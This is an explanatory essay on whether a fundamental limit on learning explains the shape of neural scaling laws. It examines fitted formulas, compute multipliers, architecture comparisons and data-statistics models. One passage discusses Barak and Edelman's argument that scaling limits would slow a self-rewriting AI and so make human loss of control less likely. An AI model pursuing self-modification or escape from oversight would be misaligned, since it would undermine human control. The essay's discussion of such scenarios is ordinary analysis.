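# Whether a fundamental limit on learning from data and compute explains the shape of neural scaling laws

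## Scaling laws, and what a limit on learning would be

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a neural network's prediction error to its size, the amount of training data, or the computation used in training. The curves are power laws, so each tenfold increase in a resource removes about the same fraction of the error that more resources can still remove. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured such curves for models that predict text in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and some of the trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude.

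Neural networks of different designs follow similar scaling curves, and researchers disagree about why. One proposal is that the curves trace a limit on every method of learning from data, neural or not. Others attribute them to the statistics of the training data or to mechanisms that today's networks share. If the curves reflect a limit on all learning, no method's error can keep falling along a steeper curve, but if shared mechanisms are the cause, replacing them might change the curve.

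### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The loss on a single token is 0.69 nats if the model gave it a probability of one half, and zero if the model gave it a probability of one. An average loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability (the geometric mean) of about 13.5%.

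Three quantities measure the scale of a model and its training. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. D is the number of training tokens. C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, which is about 6ND for a transformer (the design behind most large language models). For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more operations. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) checked this estimate against a fuller count and found the two within about 10% of each other for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters.

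### The formula

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 transformers, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Their constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. These describe one family of models, one collection of text and one way of splitting text into tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later obtained somewhat different values for the same runs in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), with E = 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37, so the exact figures are best taken as a historical example.

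E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of training can remove because text is partly unpredictable. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains that the loss of any model exactly equals the conditional entropy of the next token (how uncertain it remains for a perfect predictor) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a non-negative measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The entropy is a property of the data rather than the model, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) points out, though it also depends on how much preceding text the predictor may see, since more context never raises it. The fitted E is only an estimate of that entropy. It comes from extrapolating to unlimited parameters and data, where nobody has trained a model, and *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020)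 equates the two only under assumptions about that limit.

The other two terms make up the reducible loss. The size term, A/N^a, is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the data term, B/D^b, is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens. At a fixed compute budget, lowering one raises the other. With the published constants, Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, has a size term of 0.052 and a data term of 0.251, for a predicted loss of 1.99. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained with roughly the same compute, has 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Its terms are 0.083 and 0.163, for a predicted loss of 1.94. Chinchilla also beat Gopher in practice, across a large range of tests.

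### Exponents, coefficients and compute multipliers

If a developer always splits the compute budget well between N and D, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute alone, L − E = K/C^g. This is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The exponent g sets its slope and the coefficient K sets its height.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) uses exponents of one third for both N and D. Compute C is about 6ND, and with equal exponents the best split raises N and D in proportion, so each grows as the square root of C and the reducible loss falls as C^(-1/6). Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about 32%, since 10^(-1/6) is about 0.68, and halving it takes 2^6, or 64, times the compute. For a model at Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, which is 0.25 nats above the floor, 64 times the compute would halve that gap and lower the total loss to about 1.81.

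Small changes in the exponent greatly change how much compute it takes to halve the reducible loss. For a well-split budget, the compute exponent is g = ab/(a + b). The published Chinchilla exponents give a g of about 0.154, so halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. If g were one third, it would take 8 times. Exponents can also refer to different losses. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the total loss, with no term for irreducible loss, and found a compute exponent of 0.050, so their exponent and the one sixth above describe different quantities.

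Coefficients depend on many details. Kaplan and colleagues note that theirs depend on the vocabulary and tokenization and so have no fundamental meaning. Coefficients still matter to anyone paying for a training run, and the usual way to express this is the compute multiplier, the factor by which one method needs less compute than another to reach the same loss. If two methods share E and g but have coefficients K1 and K2, the second method's multiplier over the first is (K1/K2)^(1/g). This doesn't depend on the loss, so the advantage is the same at every scale. Because g is small, a modest reduction in the coefficient saves a lot of compute. If g is 1/6, a coefficient 10% lower cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.9.

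Real comparisons sometimes show this pattern. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) compares a new sparse design with a standard mixture-of-experts transformer (a network that uses only some of its parameters on each token). The fitted exponents agree to three digits, and the measured multiplier, between 1.13 and 1.29, shows no trend over four scales. Changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, can have the same effect. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which the Muon optimiser improved compute efficiency by about 40% over the older AdamW at every scale tested.

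When the exponents differ, the two lines diverge and no single multiplier describes the gap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time, using models of under 30 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times to reach a lower one. The paper therefore treats the efficiency gain as a function of compute. A claim that a method is "ten times more efficient" is incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

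### The compute-optimal frontier

The straight line in C that these comparisons use is the compute-optimal frontier, the lowest loss at each compute budget when model size and data are balanced for that budget. In one of their three estimates, Hoffmann and colleagues built it by overlaying all their training curves and picking the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 values of compute.

The frontier is therefore the best of the models that somebody tried, not a proved limit. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier calculated that the best use of ten times more compute was to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of that advice to the schedule for lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). The earlier runs all used the same schedule, whatever the length of training, which made short runs look worse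 than necessary. With the schedule matched to the length of training, they found that as compute increases, parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. In a direct test at 10^21 operations, a 2.8-billion-parameter model sized by the new rule reached a lower loss than a 4.7-billion-parameter model sized by the old one. The best known loss for that amount of compute had fallen without a new kind of network.

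The resulting rule of thumb, about 20 training tokens per parameter, is meant only to minimise training loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often train small models on far more tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run. The frontier is also not perfectly straight; Hoffmann and colleagues saw slight curvature in theirs and set it aside. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating a scaling law as a local empirical model, not as a universal theorem, and this seems right.

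### What a learning limit is

A learning limit is the lowest loss that any learning method could reach with given data, compute and prior knowledge. It differs from the irreducible loss, which is the loss that would remain even with unlimited resources. A learning limit determines how close any method could get to the irreducible loss with, say, a trillion tokens. It also differs from the frontier, because it applies even to methods that nobody has thought of.

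The definition has no content until four things are fixed, and people who argue about limits do not always fix the same four.

One is the distribution of the data. If a text records fair coin tosses, a learner that predicts one half every time pays 0.69 nats per toss from the start, and no amount of study improves on that: the reducible loss is zero at once. If a text repeats one sentence for ever, a sensible learner soon has nothing left to learn. Natural language lies somewhere between, and where exactly is an empirical matter. Classical learning theory often avoids it by asking for the worst case over all distributions. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, explain what this costs. For some problems the error falls exponentially with the number of examples n on every single distribution, yet the worst-case bound falls only as 1/n, because the worst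 distribution may change as n grows. Such a bound traces the upper envelope of many curves, while an experimenter with one data source sees one curve. (Bayes-optimal error and the minimax rate, two standard ways to state a limit, differ on exactly this point, the former being an average over problems and the latter a worst case.)

The learner's prior knowledge matters at least as much. Bousquet and colleagues consider classifiers that sort inputs into two groups, with noise-free labels. They represent prior knowledge as a list of candidate rules that the learner knows to contain the truth, or to come arbitrarily close to it. With one candidate on the list, the learner needs no data. With finitely many, error can fall exponentially, because a wrong rule that errs on a fraction ε of inputs agrees with all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. If the list holds every threshold on a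 line ("yes above t, no below", for any t), the best general guarantee is that error falls as 1/n. If it holds essentially every function, then for any proposed rate, however slow, there is some distribution on which error falls more slowly. They prove that, apart from trivially small lists, the optimal rate for this same sorting task is always exponential, 1/n or arbitrarily slow, depending on the list.

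How fast a learner improves also depends on how its error is measured. In *Exponential Convergence of Testing Error for Stochastic Gradient Methods*, Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach (2017) measured the error of a single learner on a single stream of noisy yes-or-no data in two ways. Its squared loss approached the optimum at a polynomial rate at best, while its rate of wrong answers approached the optimum exponentially fast. An answer is wrong only when the estimate falls on the wrong side of the decision boundary, and if the true probabilities stay a fixed distance from fifty-fifty, a moderately accurate estimate is already on the right side everywhere. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Exponential Convergence Rates of Expected Classification Errors* (2018) extends the result to logistic loss, the two-outcome version of the loss that language models minimise. The set of possible rates also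 depends on the error measure. For noise-free regression scored by absolute error, infinitely many rates are possible, according to *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2026). A limit on next-token loss therefore does not necessarily limit how often a model answers a question correctly.

Finally, limits on learning differ in the resource they restrict. A limit can apply to the number of examples, with unlimited computation allowed, or to the number of operations, and the two limits can differ greatly. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, review a family of problems in which the data contain enough information to find a hidden structure, but every known algorithm with a practical running time fails. One is the planted clique problem, where the task is to find a fully interconnected group hidden in a random network. Statisticians know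 the smallest group that can be found in principle, and they believe that efficient algorithms need a far larger one.

The effects of unique data and training steps are hard to separate in ordinary language-model training, because most runs pass over most of the data only once. D is then the number of examples the model has seen and, at a fixed batch size, is also proportional to the number of training steps. Liu and Gore argue that steps limit training more than unique data does, but an exponent measured in D during single-pass training cannot by itself show which resource is scarce.

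### Three claims to keep apart

People who say that scaling curves reflect a fundamental limit may mean that a limit exists, that it explains the shape of the curves, or that current systems are near it.

Once all four items are in place, a limit always exists, because the losses of all conceivable learners have a greatest lower bound. The limit is interesting only if it lies above the irreducible loss at the amounts of data and compute in question, which it may not. For the earlier learner with a single candidate rule, the limit is zero error with zero examples. A network that starts from random parameters and has to learn the same rule by small adjustments would still produce a learning curve, possibly a power law, but nothing about that curve would come from a limit on learning.

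A limit on learning can also exist without determining the shape of the observed curve. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) examines the method of choosing a rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. On some problems, this method's error falls as (log n)/n, where n is the number of training examples. That is not one of the three optimal rates in the same setting, so some other learner must do better on those problems. The limit therefore lies below the observed curve and has a different shape, because the extra logarithm comes from the method.

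Even if the limit does set the shape, current systems could still be far from it. A learner might discard nine in ten examples and use the rest perfectly. If the best possible reducible loss falls as D^(-1/3), this learner's reducible loss also falls as D^(-1/3), but at every D it is 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, times the limit. The waste raises the coefficient but leaves the exponent unchanged, so on logarithmic axes the learner's line is parallel to the limit and its slope doesn't reveal the waste.

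A system can also be close to the limit, at least for a while, without its loss curve having the same shape. Suppose the limit falls as D^(-1/2) and a system's reducible loss falls as D^(-1/3), and that at a billion tokens the system is only 10% above the limit. By a trillion tokens, the ratio between them has grown by a factor of 1000^(1/6), about 3.2, so the system's reducible loss is 3.5 times the lowest possible. Someone who measured the system only at the smaller scale would find it close to optimal, even though the limit does not explain its slope.

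If many architectures share an exponent, that is equally consistent with a common limit and a common weakness, and it doesn't show how close any of them is to the limit. A method that improves only the coefficient would not refute the claim that a limit sets the exponent. A better exponent, if it persists as scale grows, would prove that the older slope was not the limit's slope, because the steeper line would eventually fall below any line with the older slope, and no method can pass below a limit on all methods. Over a finite range of budgets the inference is weaker, since the steeper line may have started higher. Hoffmann and colleagues did not interpret their own slope as a limit. They compared their data exponent of 0.28 with 1/2, which theory gives as the best worst-case rate for training by noisy gradient steps, a bound that does not cover all learners. They called the fitted value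 far from 1/2 and urged later work to increase the exponents.

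## The view that scaling curves trace a common limit on learning

Hoffmann and colleagues treated the slope of their scaling curve as something to improve. Others suspect that nobody can improve it much, because there is a fundamental limit on what any system can do with a given amount of data and compute. Even if such a limit exists, every current design could still be far from it, since the curves of different designs have similar shapes but different heights.

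Barak and Edelman make a related claim in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, that "there may be fundamental 'scaling laws'" governing how well AI systems can perform with given data and computational resources. They use it to support the argument that a system rewriting its own code would meet diminishing returns, which is one of their reasons for doubting that people will lose control of AI. Their evidence is the scaling laws that researchers had already measured. They caution that none of the essay's claims is mathematically proven.

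The exact shape of the curves hardly matters for that argument. Barak and Edelman ask how much better software could do with the same hardware and data, and any ceiling on that would support their argument, whether or not it followed a power law. They acknowledge that Hoffmann and colleagues' curves differ in shape from Kaplan and colleagues', but reply that their qualitative point stands. That is fair as a point about ceilings, but the difference is awkward for anyone who wants the limit to explain the shape. Between the two papers, the best known loss for a given amount of compute fell, partly because researchers changed a training schedule, so the earlier curve can't have been a limit on every method.

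### How similar the curves are

The observation that better designs lower the curve without changing its slope predates large language models. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They drew random subsets from each training set, each about twice the size of the last, and searched at each size for the network that did best on held-out data. The experiments took roughly fifty years of GPU time.

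In one comparison, the networks learned to predict the next word from between 0.1% and 40% of a collection of about a billion words. Some were LSTMs with two or four layers. Others were recurrent highway networks, which also read one word at a time but update their memory in several stages at each word. All of them had a data exponent within about 1% of 0.0656, which means that the loss falls by about a third when the data increases 400-fold. The four-layer LSTMs were about 1.5% less accurate than the two-layer ones, but both improved at the same relative rate.

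Changing the optimiser had a similar effect. On models that predict text one character at a time, plain stochastic gradient descent gave an exponent of 0.0936 and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, gave 0.0954. Adam's curve was about 5% lower. Because the slope is so shallow, stochastic gradient descent needed about 1.7 times as much data to reach the same loss. In speech recognition, Hestness and colleagues trained two systems with very different internal structures on up to 12,000 hours of recordings, and both exponents for the character error rate were 0.299, to within 0.7%. They concluded that improvements to a model shift its error but do not appear to affect the exponent.

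These exponents describe the whole error, so they aren't comparable with the exponents of about one third for reducible loss. They also vary considerably with what the experimenter measures. For the same image classifiers, the exponent was 0.309 when only the network's first guess counted and 0.488 when any of its first five guesses could be right. In translation, two networks of fixed size had exponents of 0.360 and 0.300 when the fit allowed for a floor that each would eventually reach. When Hestness and colleagues instead took the best network at each amount of data, the exponent was about 0.128. If a limit explains these slopes, it must differ for each task and scoring method. This is consistent with a learning limit, which depends on both, but it means that no single number for "learning" explains all the curves.

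The comparison between LSTMs and transformers gives less support to the idea of a shared slope. Kaplan and colleagues trained both on the same text and plotted loss against the number of parameters, and the two sets of curves did not merge. The LSTMs predicted early tokens about as well as the transformers did but fell behind on later tokens, where a good prediction can depend on text much further back. An LSTM must compress everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. The widening compute gap that Gundlach and colleagues measured also fits this explanation, though the curves of such small models may not have settled into their long-run slopes.

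Later designs came closer to the transformer's performance. Mamba, Hyena and RWKV avoid attention, the transformer's most compute-intensive operation, which compares each token with the tokens before it. On one set of published curves, the compute needed to reach a given loss varies by a factor of only about six across these three designs and two transformers, one built with GPT-3's recipe and the other with LLaMA's later one. If all five share a compute exponent of one sixth and the same irreducible loss, the least efficient has a reducible loss about 35% higher than the most efficient at equal compute.

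Mamba and the LLaMA recipe are about level, while the GPT-3 recipe, Hyena and RWKV need roughly five times as much compute to match them. GPT-3 and LLaMA are both transformers, so a few years of refinements moved the transformer's curve about as far as replacing the transformer with Mamba did. The Mamba models in this comparison had at most about a billion parameters, and the ratios might change at larger scales.

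Hazy Research's *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (2023) controlled the comparison more tightly. It trained several attention-free designs and a LLaMA-style transformer on the same text with the same software, mostly for 10 billion tokens, and found a consistent gap in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) between the best attention-free models and the transformers. In other experiments, a network with three quarters attention-free Hyena layers and one quarter transformer layers was about twice as compute-efficient as a pure transformer, which was about twice as efficient as a pure Hyena network. Combining existing kinds of layer was therefore enough to get below the transformer's curve.

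*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, over a much wider range, using models from 80 million to 7 billion parameters and from 2 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. The xLSTM models consistently reached a lower loss for the same compute, whereas LSTMs had fallen behind transformers in the 2020 comparison. A lower loss at every budget doesn't establish that the slopes are equal, because two lines can keep their order while they spread apart. The sparse design whose fitted exponents matched those of its transformer baseline is more direct evidence of equal slopes, although that design was also a transformer.

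Among the successful designs that researchers have compared, large differences in structure usually produce only modest differences in the height of the scaling curves. Where researchers have fitted the slopes, they are often close. This pattern needs an explanation, although the older LSTM is an exception to it.

The experiments also vary different resources. Hestness and colleagues increased the data and chose the best network for each amount, while most later comparisons hold compute equal across designs. The curves for different designs could be parallel when plotted against one resource but not the other.

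### From similar curves to a limit

The case for a limit is an inference to the best explanation, which accepts a hypothesis because it would account for the evidence better than its rivals. Designs that work in different ways improve at about the same rate. This seems unlikely to be a coincidence, so they probably have a common cause. Their most obvious similarity is that they all learn from limited data with limited compute, and a bound on such learning would affect them all.

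The first difficulty is that the curves have different heights. Any given amount of compute has a single lowest achievable loss, so parallel curves at different heights cannot all reach it. If Mamba reaches some loss with a fifth of the compute that the GPT-3 recipe needs, then at least four fifths of the compute used by that recipe was wasted, and perhaps far more. The similarity between the curves can therefore support only the claim that the limit sets their slope, or exponent, while flaws in each design set the height.

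A limit on learning cannot by itself explain why the scaling curves of several imperfect designs are equally steep. The limit is a lower bound on the loss, so no curve can stay steeper than the limit's own curve forever, but a curve can be shallower, or even flat. For the slopes to match, each design's loss would also have to be a constant multiple of the limit at every scale.

Some flaws leave the slope unchanged, such as discarding nine in ten examples. Others get worse with scale, such as a memory that fills up as the text gets longer, and the older LSTM seems to have had a flaw of this kind. Anyone who thinks the limit sets the slope needs to explain why attention, recurrence and convolution (which combines tokens using learned filters) should all have only flaws that leave the slope unchanged. Without that explanation, the limit explains why nobody has found a steeper curve, but not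 why the existing curves agree.

The claim that no curve can stay steeper than the limit is better supported, because it follows from the definition of the limit. *the scaling inconsistency*, an essay on the early scaling laws, uses the same logic to relate compute to data. A training run cannot use more examples than its batch size (examples per step) multiplied by the number of steps. Its loss therefore can't go below the minimum for that many examples, however much compute it uses. A forecast in which loss falls quickly with compute while the data hardly grows must eventually predict a loss below that minimum, which is impossible.

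Kaplan and colleagues' compute exponent of 0.050 implies that the total loss falls by 11% for each tenfold increase in compute, for which they recommended using only 1.8 times as much data. For this forecast to remain possible indefinitely, the minimum loss achievable with a given amount of data would have to fall by 11% every time the data grew 1.8 times, which requires a data exponent of about 0.2. But the exponents in Hestness and colleagues' language-modelling experiments were all below 0.1. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, under which data grows as the square root of compute, would lower the requirement to 0.1.

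This calculation relies on data exponents measured on particular networks, and a better learner might have a higher exponent. The clash shows that the two fitted curves could not both continue, but not where the true minimum lies. Still, an extrapolation in compute that seems secure can conflict with a limit on data long before anyone observes the conflict in a training run.

The limit may also be steeper than every curve measured so far. If reducible loss falls as C^(-1/6) for today's networks and as C^(-1/3) at the limit, then cutting it tenfold takes today's networks a million times more compute, while an ideal learner would need only a thousand times more. The limit would then exist but be unrelated to the observed slope, and the measured curves would look exactly as they do now.

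In his talk *Does the Efficiency Compute Frontier Represent New Physics?*, Neil Gunther argues that the frontier is not a law of nature. He bases this on a model of the dynamics inside a neural network. The model produces a power law with an exponent of 0.05, which matches the frontier, and he reads the exponent as a sign of strong correlations between parts of the network. If the model is right, the frontier could arise from how neural networks work, without a general limit on learning.

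That is a rival explanation but not a refutation. Many models can produce a straight line on logarithmic axes, so matching such a line is a weak test of any of them. The exponent of 0.05 also agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' fit to total loss, and a curve of that form would eventually fall below the irreducible loss. The formula can describe the measured range, but neither a law of nature nor a complete model of a network could have that form at every scale.

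### Selection, and curves that seldom cross

The designs also have a great deal in common, though the inference assumes they share little apart from being learners. The language models in these comparisons are all neural networks that learn by gradient steps to predict the next piece of text, using similar collections of text. Replacing attention with recurrence is a narrow change to the architecture. It doesn't test what would happen with a different objective, a different way of adjusting the parameters, or a learner that isn't a network. Evidence that narrow changes make little difference is no reason to think that broad ones would also make little difference, though people who discuss scaling laws sometimes treat it as one.

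Selection also affects which scaling curves researchers see. A new architecture that scales badly in small tests is unlikely to get a large training run or a paper, so most published curves come from designs that nearly match or beat the transformer. Hestness and colleagues made a similar selection by comparing only the architectures with the best published results in each field, which was reasonable for their purposes.

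Their tuning may also have straightened the curves. When the word models began to drift above the trend at 10% of the dataset, and the character models at 2%, Hestness and colleagues took the drift as a sign of poor training settings and searched for better ones. Larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. This is good practice for finding the best loss a design can reach. But they searched further only when results fell above the line, which makes straight, parallel lines somewhat more likely whatever the true curves look like.

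There is a little evidence from outside deep learning. Hestness and colleagues show that when a learner predicts a weighted coin by counting its past outcomes, the error falls as a power law with an exponent of 0.5. They also cite a 2001 experiment in which much older kinds of learner chose between commonly confused words, and the error appeared to follow a power law in the amount of text. Power laws are evidently not unique to deep networks. But the argument for a common limit also requires evidence that quite different learners have the same exponent on the same problem. The coin result doesn't provide this, because predicting a coin is a much simpler problem than language.

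One reply to the selection objection is that the curves seldom cross. If slopes varied freely between designs, some of the designs that survived selection would start behind others and overtake them as compute grew. In practice, a design that starts ahead of another tends to stay ahead across the whole range, as though each had a fixed compute multiplier. Filtering out bad designs would explain why the remaining curves are close together, but it would not obviously explain why they stay in the same order.

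The reply has some force, but less than it seems to, because the slopes are shallow and the tested ranges are short. Suppose a leading design has a compute exponent of one sixth, and a second design initially needs six times as much compute to reach the same loss. The second design's reducible loss is then about 35% higher at equal compute. To overtake within a hundredfold range of compute, it would need an exponent above 0.23. An exponent of 0.20 would be a very valuable improvement, but the second design would draw level only after compute had grown about 8,000-fold, so a hundredfold experiment would show no crossing. Curves can also keep their order without being parallel if the design that starts behind improves more slowly, as the LSTM did relative to the transformer. Fitted exponents with realistic error bars are much better evidence than the absence of crossings.

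Selection might even make the limit view's missing premise unnecessary. Suppose that a limit rules out slopes steeper than some value, and that researchers abandon designs with shallower slopes because those designs fall further behind as scale increases. The remaining designs would then cluster near the limit's slope at various heights, which is roughly the pattern in the published comparisons. The limit view would not have to assume that every design has only harmless flaws, since researchers would have abandoned the designs whose flaws made their slopes shallower.

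But a weaker bound would produce the same cluster. The steepest slope might be the best that gradient-trained networks can achieve, or the statistics of text might impose it only on certain kinds of learners, and a different method could do better. Another pair of parallel curves from the same family would not distinguish between these possibilities. A learner built on other principles might distinguish between them if it had the same exponent on the same text. The experiments that report a changed exponent in networks might also do so if the change persists at large scale.

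## The view that the data set the shape of the curve

Natural data contain a few very important patterns and a long list of others that matter less and less. For example, a few English words appear on nearly every page, while most are rare. If importance falls as a power law along this list and learners pick up the patterns roughly in order, then the remaining loss, which is the combined importance of the patterns not yet learned, also falls as a power law. On this view, the data determine the slope of a scaling curve, and the network's design mostly affects its height.

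This view can explain why imperfect designs should have parallel curves, which the argument for a common limit could not. If one design learns a pattern from one example and another needs ten, both move down the same list of patterns, but the slower one needs about ten times as much data to reach any given point. Its curve is therefore higher but has the same slope.

### Learning the list in order

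In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) built a minimal model of this process. The data come from infinitely many items, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with a fixed label, as a word might have a part of speech. Each example is a randomly drawn item and its label, and item i is drawn with probability p_i. The learner stores the examples in a table, so it recalls the label of any item it has seen before and makes an error on any item it hasn't.

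After n examples, the chance that item i is still missing from the table is (1 − p_i)^n, and the chance that the next test is about it is p_i. The expected error is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^n over all items.

Let p_i be proportional to i^-(1+α), for some α above zero. The factor (1 − p_i)^n is close to e^(-n·p_i), which is near zero for items much more common than one in n and near one for items much rarer. This puts a cutoff at the item k whose probability is about 1/n. Ignoring constants, k^-(1+α) = 1/n, so k = n^(1/(1+α)). The error is roughly the total probability of the items beyond k, which is proportional to k^-α, so the error falls as n^(-α/(1+α)).

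If α is 1, the probabilities are 0.61/i² and the error falls as the inverse square root of the amount of data. After 10,000 examples, the cutoff is near item 78 and the learner fails about 0.7% of tests. After a million, the cutoff is near item 780 and the learner fails about 0.07%, so a hundred times the data cuts the error tenfold. Learning is slower when α is smaller, because rare items hold more of the probability. If α is 0.1, the exponent is 0.091 and a hundred times the data cuts the error by only a third.

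The curve is different for other lists of items. If there are only m items, all equally common, the error falls exponentially. If the list is endless and the probabilities fall exponentially along it, the error falls as 1/n. Hutter notes that models with a fixed number of parameters typically have exponents of 1/2 or 1, depending on the loss. The slopes measured on large networks are shallower, and he conjectures that any explanation of them requires data of unbounded complexity.

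Single words are poor candidates for the items on the list. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. This corresponds to an α near zero, for which the formula gives an exponent near zero. The list would also have to end somewhere, because otherwise its probabilities would add up to more than one. When Hutter ran his learner on about 20,000 words from a book, the error followed an approximate power law, but over longer stretches it fell faster than the fitted line because the vocabulary was finite. If lists of patterns explain the slopes of language models' scaling curves, the patterns are probably richer than single words.

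Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, extend the argument to model size and training time. They write the reducible loss as a sum over patterns, each contributing its frequency times the fraction of it that the network has not yet learned. They assume that networks learn more frequent patterns first. When the patterns are ranked by frequency, the network has therefore learned nearly all of those before a certain point, the frontier, and almost none of those after it. More of any resource lowers the loss by moving the frontier down the ranking. For data, the result matches Hutter's. They also prove that the exponent stays the same if a network must see each pattern several times before learning it, which is the explanation of parallel curves given above.

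In this account, only the data exponent depends on the data alone, while the exponents for model size and training steps also depend on the network and how it is trained. Zou and colleagues assume that the frontier moves as a power of model size N, which depends on how well the architecture uses its parameters. The exponent for steps depends on how strongly training favours frequent patterns. In one of their synthetic tasks, where Hutter's α would be 0.5, the data exponent is one third. The frontier moved as N^0.53, which implies a size exponent of about 0.27. A network that stored a fixed number of patterns per parameter would have a size exponent of 0.5. So even if this account is right, a better architecture could steepen the curve in N, and a better training method could steepen the curve in steps.

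The experiments in *Effective Frontiers* use an artificial vocabulary of 1,000 tokens with frequencies that the researchers chose. The results confirm that the formulas follow from the assumptions, but artificial data can't show whether real text breaks down into separate patterns with power-law frequencies.

A related version of the view measures a pattern's importance by variance instead of frequency. The covariance matrix of a dataset records how strongly each pair of features varies together. Its eigenvectors are independent directions of variation, and each one's eigenvalue gives the amount of variation along it. In large collections of text or images, the eigenvalues fall roughly as a power law, with a few large ones for broad factors and many small ones for finer detail. A linear network provably learns the directions with large eigenvalues faster. If ordinary networks do much the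 same, more training or more parameters let them resolve finer detail, and the loss follows the tail of the eigenvalue spectrum.

A direction in the data can account for much of the variation in a text and still be useless for predicting the next token. The spectrum also depends on the features used to describe the data, and language models develop their own features during training. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* makes this point about kernel methods, which learn with fixed features. Their exponents depend on how well the target lines up with the spectrum, so theories about them offer limited guidance on language models. The spectrum doesn't explain why natural data should have a power law, either.

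### When the data limit every learner

Hutter's learner only memorises. If each item is labelled by whether its number is odd or even, this learner still fails on every item it hasn't seen, and with an α of 1 its error falls as n^(-1/2). A learner that considers the odd-even rule can adopt it after a few dozen examples and then correctly label items that never appear in its training data. The items and their frequencies are the same for both learners, so a power law in the data does not by itself limit what a learner can achieve. Hutter lists learners that generalise among the extensions he has yet to work out, and he doesn't know whether his formula for the exponent holds outside his model.

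*Effective Frontiers* has the same gap. Zou and colleagues count a pattern as unlearned if it is absent from the training set, arguing that no learning rule can reliably reduce the error on it. That is true only if the other patterns carry no information about the missing one.

If each label were instead set by a fair coin toss, no learner could use the seen items to do better than chance on a new one, and Hutter's power law would be a true limit. Text probably contains both rules and arbitrary facts. Someone who has learned to add can complete sums they have never seen, but knowing the capital of France is little help with the capital of Mongolia. How far the data limit all learners depends on how much of text resembles the capitals, which word counts don't measure.

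Entropy is a better guide, because it measures the uncertainty that remains after a predictor has used every regularity. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg re-examined Claude Shannon's measurements of how predictable printed English is. Hilberg's hypothesis is that the total entropy of a passage of t tokens is ht plus a term proportional to t^s, with s between 0 and 1. The first term is irreducible randomness, h per token, and the second is what a reader learns from the passage. The uncertainty of the next token after t tokens is the rate at which the total grows, so it exceeds h by an amount proportional to t^(s−1). More context therefore always helps, but the benefit diminishes as a power law. A source with a finite number of internal states can't follow this pattern, because its second term stops growing.

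Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derives a bound on learning from Hilberg's hypothesis by treating the training set as the preceding text. A trained model can draw only on prior knowledge and the training tokens. Even a Bayes-optimal model, whose prior knowledge covers everything about how text arises except the particular facts in it, could not have an average loss on new text lower than the entropy of that text given the training tokens. If that entropy obeys Hilberg's hypothesis, the reducible loss can't keep falling faster than t^-(1−s), whatever the architecture. Dębowski proves a version of this for test passages of limited length, with the loss measured wherever in the later text it is worst.

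Dębowski also connects the bound to word frequencies, using a toy source in which every token names a fact and gives its value. If the names follow Hutter's power law, the number of different facts in t tokens grows as t^(1/(1+α)), like Hutter's cutoff. Each new fact adds entropy, so s equals 1/(1+α), and 1 − s equals Hutter's exponent. This step requires every fact to contain some minimum amount of information that nobody could work out from the earlier facts. Coin-toss labels meet this condition, unlike labels set by the odd-even rule. Dębowski describes the toy source as an abstraction of how text conveys knowledge, and he leaves weaker conditions as an open problem.

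The bound's numerical value is uncertain. Dębowski cites estimates of about 0.8 for s, stable across quite different languages and writing systems, which would cap the data exponent at 0.2. He compares that cap with the data exponent Kaplan and colleagues reported, 0.095, which is well below it. But Hoffmann and colleagues reported 0.28, and the reanalysis of their runs put it at 0.37. Both values exceed the cap, so if the cap were right, neither curve could continue indefinitely.

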